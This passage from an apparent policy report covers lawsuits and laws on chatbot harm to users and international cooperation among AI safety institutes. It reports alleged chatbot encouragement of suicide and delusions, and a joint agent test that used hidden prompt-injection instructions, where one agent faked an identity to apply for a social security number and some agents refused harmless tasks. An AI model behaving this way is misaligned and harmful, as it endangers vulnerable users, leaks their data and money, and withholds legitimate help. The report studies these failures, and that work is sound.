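Consumer-protection law lets a state sue over misleading statements, generally without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt. Florida sued OpenAI in June, adding product liability and negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

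Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The alleged harms include suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent.

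In the US, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The EU and UK also look at the intended purpose. A general-purpose assistant can therefore answer millions of medical questions without going through the medical device checks that an app sold as a treatment for depression would face.

Some plaintiffs rely on professional licensing laws instead. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, JCOTS reports. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. They argue that this was practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

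Smaller losses can also lead to liability. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer in British Columbia for its chatbot's misinformation. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since passed AB 316, which prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

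### The Raine case

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and offered to help write a suicide note. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help show that a safer design was feasible.

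OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use.

Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a dangerous reply to the next message. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI had a safeguard, but a court would also have to consider whether the company knew the safeguard was failing. The terms of use seem a weak defence, since a suicidal teenager is a foreseeable user of a product that millions of teenagers use.

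The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, to proceed together in San Francisco. In the eight cases described in the request for coordination, five families are suing over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Only two of the eight cases involve minors, so a law that protected only children would not cover the other six.

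In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis from which they are now recovering.

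### The Character.AI cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing it to failed suits over music, films and video games. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the company's two main arguments: that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars claims that speech harmed a user, and that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to intangible ideas.

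In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she decided only whether the case could go forward, not whether the app was defective or caused the death.

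Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a long trial, but no jury considered the evidence and no appeals court ruled on the arguments about speech and products.

How much people collect from a settlement or court award also depends on whether the company can pay. Character.AI is reportedly in bankruptcy, which generally pauses private suits against a company and leaves claimants competing for whatever money remains. This is a reason to require safeguards, particularly from small companies, before anyone is hurt.

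### Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether its words are speech

Chatbots are hard to classify under US product liability law because the alleged defect is often in their words. A chair that collapses is plainly a product, but courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book of bad advice as a defective product.

Conway's distinction works well for some features. A missing age check or a reminder that never appears is a design defect whatever the characters write. Sycophancy is harder to classify because training produces the tendency, but it can harm a user only through particular sentences. A court could reasonably treat the training as a design choice when the same failure appears in thousands of conversations, and tests like those described earlier could provide evidence of that pattern.

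A company may claim that the right to free speech protects a chatbot's output as the company's own expression, and users may claim a right to receive that output. JCOTS notes that US courts have upheld a right to listen, so the users' claim could survive even if the company's fails. But neither claim would necessarily protect every reply. For example, courts can hold people liable for fraud even when they commit it only through words.

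Social media cases offer some guidance. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that algorithms that predict which posts will interest a child are not protected speech (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). In Los Angeles, another judge upheld a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). These rulings help plaintiffs who complain about features that keep people using a product. They help less with complaints about what a chatbot wrote, because a chatbot composes its own text instead of selecting other people's posts as a feed does.

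Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most liability for information that somebody else provides. An AI company will find it harder to claim this protection for replies its own model wrote, though courts have not yet settled the question.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

A civil plaintiff generally has to show that the defect more likely than not contributed to the injury. The person's earlier problems don't automatically defeat the claim, because a careless defendant is usually liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. OpenAI's evidence about Raine's history therefore matters most if it suggests that he would have died anyway. The Habib family's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental health problems. That would make this defence harder, but families may not know about such problems.

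Population statistics may not settle an individual case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten in every 100,000 vulnerable teenagers would kill themselves in a year without chatbots, and that 15 do so with them. Chatbots would be responsible for five of the 15 deaths. But a family that relied only on these figures would lose, because there would be just a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the death. The transcripts can raise that chance if they show, for instance, that the teenager planned to tell his mother and the chatbot talked him out of it.

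A company's liability may also depend on what it knew. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and both estates sued. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that a chatbot might contribute differently to a suicide than to a killing, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other, Courthouse News reports.

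In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, which will make it difficult for the company to plead ignorance about later cases. Raine died six months before the estimates appeared, so his parents need evidence of what the company knew before he died. If liability depends on knowledge, a company may decide it is safer not to measure harms. Laws that require measurement can reduce that incentive.

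### California's and New York's chatbot laws

New York passed the first US law specifically about companion chatbots in 2025, and California followed with SB 243. The table compares the two as enacted.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Systems covered | AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and discussing personal matters | AI that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations |
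| Notice that it is not human | At the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours | When a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, always, with a break reminder every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | A published protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service |
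| Sexual content | No specific rule | Reasonable measures to prevent explicit images, or encouragement of sexual conduct, for known minors |
| Reports | None | Yearly from July 2027, on crisis referrals and protocols |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The definition of a companion chatbot in California's SB 243 could include ChatGPT, since people use it for company and it can remember them. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but ChatGPT has other uses. According to analyses cited by JCOTS, however, the long list of exemptions might let mainstream providers avoid the law's requirements. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after industry representatives secured changes, including exemptions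 for smart speakers and some video game characters.

The right to sue may be California's most important provision. In New York, the maximum penalty is about $5.5 million a year, which a large provider could easily afford, and the attorney general has to choose to bring the case. But a Californian user must still show that the violation caused an injury, which again raises the problem of causation.

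California's reports will be of limited use for comparing companies. Each company must state how many times it referred someone to a crisis service in the previous year. A company whose software misses most suicidal users will report few referrals and may look safer than one whose software works well. The reports would be much more informative if companies also stated what share of suicidal conversations their software detects.

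### The 2026 state bills

Legislators in 34 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Many proposals copied SB 243. They typically require regular notices that the chatbot is not human, crisis referrals, safety reports, and stricter protection for minors, and they leave enforcement to the attorney general. Most also forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals.

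Virginia considered two chatbot bills that differed in scope. The House bill would have covered any provider of a companion chatbot, while the Senate bill would have covered chatbots in general, but only from operators with at least 500,000 monthly users. The Senate bill would have required these operators to report deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies linked to their chatbots within 15 days. It also included fines of up to $50,000 per violation per day and would have allowed injured users to sue. Neither bill passed, and the legislature sent both to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study.

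Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The House of Representatives had approved the KIDS Act, which would require crisis resources and break reminders for minors. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban minors from using AI companions.

### Regulating design or content

JCOTS recommends that Virginia target design features rather than content because it attributes the emotional risks largely to design. A design rule could prevent many bad replies that a ban on specified content would have to address one by one. It may also be easier to defend in court, because US judges are usually most suspicious of laws that single out speech for its subject or message.

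Its proposals include reminding users to take a break every two hours, summarizing their use after each session, and making it no harder to leave a chat or delete an account than to stay. By default, a chatbot would be less sycophantic and would not use personal pronouns, simulate empathy, or engage in romance or sex. Adults could turn on some of the restricted features through an account, but romance would be off by default for minors.

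The distinction is clear for exits and reminders but less so for pronouns. A rule about whether a chatbot can write "I" regulates its words, even if lawmakers call it something else. The ban on simulated empathy also goes further than the evidence supports. In the experiments described earlier, a caring chatbot relieved loneliness better than a formal one, and a month with a warm chatbot did not measurably harm the average person's emotional health. The case for requiring an easy exit is much stronger, since it takes nothing away from users.

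JCOTS would apply its rules to all chatbots, but it cites evidence for treating companion chatbots more strictly. In a test of 25 chatbots with simulated teenagers in a health crisis, general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2%. One solution, which JCOTS also suggests, is to set the same minimum requirements for all providers and let them earn exemptions by demonstrating low risk.

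### Rules outside the United States

*European Union.* Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI companion that makes lonely users feel guilty for leaving might break these rules, but a regulator would have to show that it materially changed their behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Accidental sycophancy is harder to bring under the ban because the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, though the ban covers harmful effects as well as aims.

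The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also largely settles whether a chatbot is a product, because it explicitly includes software. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, and lets courts presume a defect or causation in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply only to products that companies put on the market after that date.

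*Australia.* Industry codes registered under Australia's online-safety law have applied to AI companions since March 2026. They require providers to keep children from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, including by checking ages where the risk is high. The regulator, eSafety, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Because the codes regulate content, they do much less to address chatbots that make teenagers dependent on them without producing such material.

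*United Kingdom.* The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share characters and content with one another. It was not written for private conversations between one user and a model, and some chatbots fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would still not cover much of the harm described in this report, because conduct such as flattering a deluded user is not illegal.

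*Canada.* After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described Canada as the only G7 country with neither an online-harms law nor a digital safety regulator. It proposed reviving an earlier bill and extending it to consumer chatbots. An independent regulator would oversee companies, which would have to assess risks, publish plans to reduce them and design their products for users' ages. Canadian users can already bring ordinary civil claims, as one did in the Air Canada case.

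### Objections to new duties

Liability may reduce access to help, because a company that fears lawsuits may stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all. JCOTS cites a survey in which 13.1% of young Americans (about 5.4 million) had used generative AI for mental health advice. Some would have had no one else to ask. Virginia's House bill would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were "capable of" encouraging self-harm, and a determined tester can probably make almost any language model do that. A standard based on how often a model fails in realistic tests would protect minors without amounting to a ban.

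*Loss of privacy.* Laws that protect minors can push providers to check ages, which reduces privacy, as described earlier. SB 243 partly avoids this by applying its rules for minors only to users the operator knows are minors, but this gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. Crisis duties can be even more intrusive. Virginia's Senate bill would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. If three million Virginians used ChatGPT each week (an invented number), OpenAI's estimate of explicit suicidal planning would imply about 4,500 notifications a week, not counting false alarms or other kinds of crisis.

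*Conflicting rules.* New York requires a notice every three hours, while Virginia's bills would have required one every 30 minutes. A company could have complied with both by following the stricter rule everywhere, but all its users would then have been interrupted six times as often as New York requires. Differing definitions of a companion are more expensive to deal with, since a start-up may need a lawyer in each state to learn whether its product is one. A federal law could solve this, and one House proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block states from regulating the same matters. However, a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones.

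JCOTS recommends legislation despite the shortage of population-wide evidence noted earlier. It argues that severe harm to individuals has been enough to justify rules for other unsafe products, and that voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed. This argument is convincing for crisis protocols and incident reports, which are useful even if chatbots cause only a small part of users' distress. It is weaker for compulsory reminders, which might upset the users they are meant to protect.

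JCOTS proposes reviewing any new law after a year, using the risk assessments, incident reports and complaints the law would generate. It also suggests that Virginia's mental health agency collect data from local services on crises linked to digital products. This data would be especially valuable because it would come from the people who treat patients, not from the companies whose products are under review.

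## Joint work by governments and international partners

A chatbot law applies in one state or country, but people use the same few chatbots in most of the world. When OpenAI retrains ChatGPT, the new model reaches people in dozens of countries at about the same time, and many of their governments have nobody who can test it. Governments have therefore begun to share the work, mainly through AI safety institutes such as the UK's AISI. Little of this joint work has dealt with harm to users so far.

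### What governments can share

Tests are the easiest thing to share, because they consist mostly of text and code. If the UK's institute writes a test of whether chatbots disclose that they are AI, Kenya's can run it instead of writing its own. Results are as easy to copy but more sensitive, since a company may have let one government test an unreleased model in confidence. Institutes can also lend each other staff or share access to models. The UK and the US agreed to do both in April 2024, according to AISI.

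Governments can also pool money for research. AISI's Alignment Project funds work on keeping AI systems reliable and controllable. By February 2026, it had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. Computer Weekly lists Australia's institute among the project's supporters, along with companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

User harm is a good subject for joint work because it depends heavily on where the user lives. A chatbot that recognises a veiled mention of suicide in English may miss one in Telugu. Advice to call a crisis line is useless in a country without one, and advice to tell a relative may be risky where families consider suicidal thoughts a disgrace. Researchers in London can have a test translated into Kiswahili, but they need Kenyans to judge whether the chatbot's reply would help someone in Nairobi.

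Joint work would also help researchers measure rare harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a chatbot had that rate and a new version doubled it, researchers would need about 34,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Across both versions, that is 33 times as many people as took part in the UK institute's month-long trial, but only about 6,700 in each of ten countries. None of the agreements described below provides for such a trial.

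### The international network and its change of name

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they planned to advance research, develop common ways to test AI, agree on how to interpret the tests, and help countries at all levels of development take part. All four plans are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything it doesn't want to.

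In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the UK as its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the new name as a move towards rigorous, comparable evaluation and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks. Dropping the word "safety" need not be bad for users, since the study of user harm badly needs better measurement, but the effect on users depends on what the members choose to measure.

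In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agree, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, estimate their uncertainty, and check for serious errors, for example by reading transcripts. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. Companies don't always follow these points. For example, OpenAI didn't make clear what it had counted in its reliability figure for long conversations.

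The members also listed five questions that remain open:

- whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should test first when money and time are short
- how much they should publish
- how closely they should all follow one report template
- how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it

For user harm, the answer to the first question should be yes, because counting how often a chatbot writes "I missed you" is of little use without a theory of how those words could isolate somebody. The last question may matter most, because users talk to products, which add system prompts, age checks and alerts to parents to the underlying model.

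### What the first guidance leaves out

The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance advises outside evaluators on tests that software grades, mostly tests of what a model can do. It excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and "human uplift studies", which measure whether people do a task better with AI than with, for example, an internet search. It also excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

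Those exclusions cover most of the methods for studying user harm. DelusionEval, SIM-VAIL and the tests of sycophancy all measure propensity, since any capable model can flatter a user and the question is how often it does. The Oxford trial of medical advice resembles an uplift study. The network made these exclusions because new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. It may cover the other kinds of evaluation later, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives particular priority to the capabilities of agents.

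Some of the guidance is still useful for measuring user harm. It recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who automate may start to favour things that software can score easily, such as whether a reply contains a helpline number.

Three members have since proposed answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and measures that cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. France's institute suggests that evaluators first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then start with quick tests. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. That exception rarely applies to user harm, because test material such as conversations about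 loneliness would not help with either. But Canada's institute also worries that published questions may end up in training data, a concern that applies to tests of any kind.

### Inside a joint test of leaked data and fraud

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run several joint tests. An early exercise tested two open-weight models with 6,000 newly translated prompts across ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the next exercise, which tested AI agents. Nine members took part, and only the US did not. Singapore led the work on leaked personal data and fraud, and the UK led a separate part on cybersecurity.

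The researchers adapted most of their tasks from public tests and wrote imitation tools, such as an email program that did not actually send messages. They translated the resulting 156 English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models attempted every task once in each language. The report calls the larger one Model A and the smaller, open-weight one Model B.

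The tasks were of three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it attempted the user's request without following the hidden instruction. The third kind, which the researchers used only to test for data leaks, involved no attacker. For example, an agent might have to post some tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password, or send information to a person who shared a name with several other contacts. It passed if it asked the user what to do or did the job without leaking anything.

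Native speakers or people with expertise in each language judged the results. Model A passed 46% of tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, and between 14% and 35% depending on the language. The pass rate was about 35% for both leaked data and fraud. The best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were about 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safeguards built for conversation work less well once a model can act.

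The agents passed 35% of tasks, and the 65% they failed include cases where an agent refused a harmless request or could not use its tools, as well as cases where it leaked data or committed fraud. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. Many of the fraud tasks also tested misuse rather than harm to the user. About 50 of the 79 came from collections of harmful requests, so the person instructing the agent was usually the fraudster. Measuring harm to users requires separate results for hidden instructions and careless leaks.

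The differences between languages are also uncertain. With 156 tasks, chance alone could shift a model's score by about eight percentage points either way. Scores were somewhat higher in English overall, at about 40%, but this held only for Model A. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and treat their numbers cautiously.

Their results on LLM judges are more useful. One judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When they disagreed with humans, the judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. A judge that clinicians have checked only in English could therefore be much less reliable for a suicidal user who writes in Hindi.

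People disagreed with one another too, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents also detected that the situation was artificial. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

The report does not name the models, so readers can't use it to choose an agent. The researchers were more interested in improving testing methods than in rating products, and the exercise succeeded in that respect because it led to a better test. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) then used more realistic tools to test agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They looked for five kinds of risk, including failing to recognise that a password is sensitive and failing to notice that a message is going outside the company.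 Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* notes that researchers have studied such accidents less than deliberate attacks. For most users, accidental leaks, such as an agent sending a payslip to the wrong colleague, may be the more likely danger.

### Agreements between two countries

The UK has signed agreements with several countries, and the three below show how the emphasis varies.

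| Partner and date | What the governments plan to do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, May 2024 | Share expertise and computing power; exchange staff; work with the US on research into AI's effects on social systems | Safe development and use of AI in society |
| Australia, May 2026 | Share information on capabilities, risks and testing; do joint research; support the international network | Emerging risks in general, with cyber-attacks prominent in the UK's announcement |
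| Germany, June 2026 | Share testing methods; align research priorities; exchange knowledge between teams | Security, including cybersecurity |

The Canadian agreement is the most concrete. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the UK's institute would share part of its priority access to a national supercomputing resource with Canada's institute for joint research. The three-way research with the US is on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the social systems in which people use AI. Those systems could include schools or health services whose users come to depend on chatbots, though the governments did not mention these examples.

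Australia and the UK describe their memorandum differently. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* puts cyber-attacks near the top, while the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not mention them and presents the memorandum as part of a plan to keep Australians safe. The difference may reflect the priorities of the two countries' institutes. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists monitoring the actual effects of AI on families and communities as one of the institute's tasks. If the institute does this monitoring, the memorandum gives it a way to share its findings with the UK.

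The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* is mostly about security, and Germany's interior ministry is one of the partners. This statement, the Canadian text and the Australian overview do not mention chatbots, emotional reliance or users' mental health.

The UK institute's output has a similar balance. Of about 40 posts on AISI's blog between February and October 2026, at least ten were about AI's ability to carry out or defend against cyber-attacks. Only two, *RealityTest* and *Ask Don't Tell*, reported research on how a chatbot treats the person using it. Blog posts are a crude measure, because a single large trial may take more work than the research behind several posts. There is also a reasonable case for the emphasis, because a cyber-attack could harm millions of people in a day and governments have secret intelligence about attackers that universities lack.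 Universities can study loneliness without a government's help, although few can afford a trial with thousands of people.

### Principles for children and warnings about adults

On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers met in Paris and agreed their first common approach to protecting children online. According to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, the principles cover risks from AI chatbots, and the ministers expect companies to build in safety from the start and check users' ages effectively. They also want online platforms to share more data with parents and researchers to show how digital services affect children's well-being.

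Better access to data could matter most, because companies hold nearly all the evidence about how children use chatbots. But the principles don't cover adults, and the announcement contains no deadline or penalty. Each government would have to turn the principles into law or persuade companies to follow them.

The International AI Safety Report covers adults as well. More than 100 independent experts contributed to it, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries. The 2026 edition states that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. It adds that early evidence links reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking. The report reviews existing studies and does not measure harm itself, but it gives governments with very different policies a shared account of the evidence to start from.

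SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports on a workshop run by the World Health Organization's first partner centre on AI ethics in health, at Delft University of Technology. The more than 30 specialists who took part recommended treating the use of generative AI, including general-purpose assistants as well as mental health apps, as a public mental health concern. They also recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Governments do not have to adopt these recommendations.

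Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could become an early version of the side-effect reporting used for medicines, but only if the signatories count a user's suicide or psychiatric emergency as a serious incident.

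### Research agreements with companies

Some institutes have also made agreements with AI companies. In May 2026 the UK's institute and Microsoft agreed to develop ways to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards. They will also study how conversational AI interacts with users "in sensitive contexts", according to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the user research in almost the same words. The UK institute also has agreements with Google DeepMind and the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Australia's institute has memorandums with leading AI companies.

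The Microsoft agreement is promising for users because it could combine Microsoft's detector for risk factors with the UK institute's experience of large randomised trials. The two organisations could test whether people whose chatbots often plead with them to stay are lonelier or less independent six months later, though neither has announced such a study.

These agreements are voluntary, so a company can withhold the information that would embarrass it most. Institutes can reduce their dependence on companies by doing research that doesn't need company permission, such as the UK institute's trials. They can also test any public chatbot. But they can't count crises among real users without the companies' logs, or check a new model before release unless its developer lets them.

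### A coalition of researchers and campaigners

Academic psychologists formed their own alliance, the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, in February 2026, according to Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group that joined the launch. The coalition has since dropped "Harms" from its name. It held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR, in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended.

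SmarterArticles reports that the participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including suicide and other acute crises, learning, relationships, overreliance and child development. They plan to share research infrastructure, coordinate funding, and keep a literature review up to date. This could make future trials easier to compare than past trials on loneliness.

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped found the coalition, also described a survey of more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. More than half used chatbots, and two to four children in each classroom (8–16% of a class of 25) said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. The survey can't show whether chatbots caused this preference or whether these children already found their classmates difficult.

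The coalition's founders include campaign groups, and its literature review calls the project a joint effort "to bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can bring money, public attention and families willing to share their experiences. But one partner's representative told the conference that "we are in a public health emergency," and researchers may find it awkward to tell such an audience that a trial found no measurable harm. The coalition could guard against this by registering its studies in advance and publishing every result.

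### Measurements and promises

The joint tests are the only arrangements between governments that have produced measurements relevant to user harm, and they measured what AI agents did with simulated tools. The evidence on real people comes from the UK institute's own trials. The two-country agreements, the G7 principles and the Paris Call are statements of intent. Microsoft and the UK institute have not yet reported results from their planned research on users.

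Members of the network do not have to take part in joint tests or act on the results. The US did not take part in the test of agents, even though many of the most popular AI companies are American. The network does not include China, any country in Latin America, or India, which hosted a global AI summit in 2026. Joint tests can still cover Chinese models whose weights are public, because anyone can run them. The UK and US institutes tested one of these, Kimi K3, together in July 2026. They reported on its ability to carry out cyber-attacks but not on how it treats distressed users.

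Money is another constraint, particularly for poorer members. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests joint funding, which could pay for a permanent secretariat and help members who can't otherwise afford to join working groups. Without joint funding, the richer institutes will tend to choose the subjects of joint work.

One advantage of voluntary cooperation is that countries that disagree about whether to ban AI companions for teenagers can still agree on how to measure the companions' effects on them, while a binding treaty might take years. The network could start by testing how chatbots respond to suicidal users. It already has people who can translate and grade conversations in nine languages, and VERA-MH has published criteria it could use. The network would need to add clinicians who speak those languages and know the local services, and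 it would need to name the products it tests.
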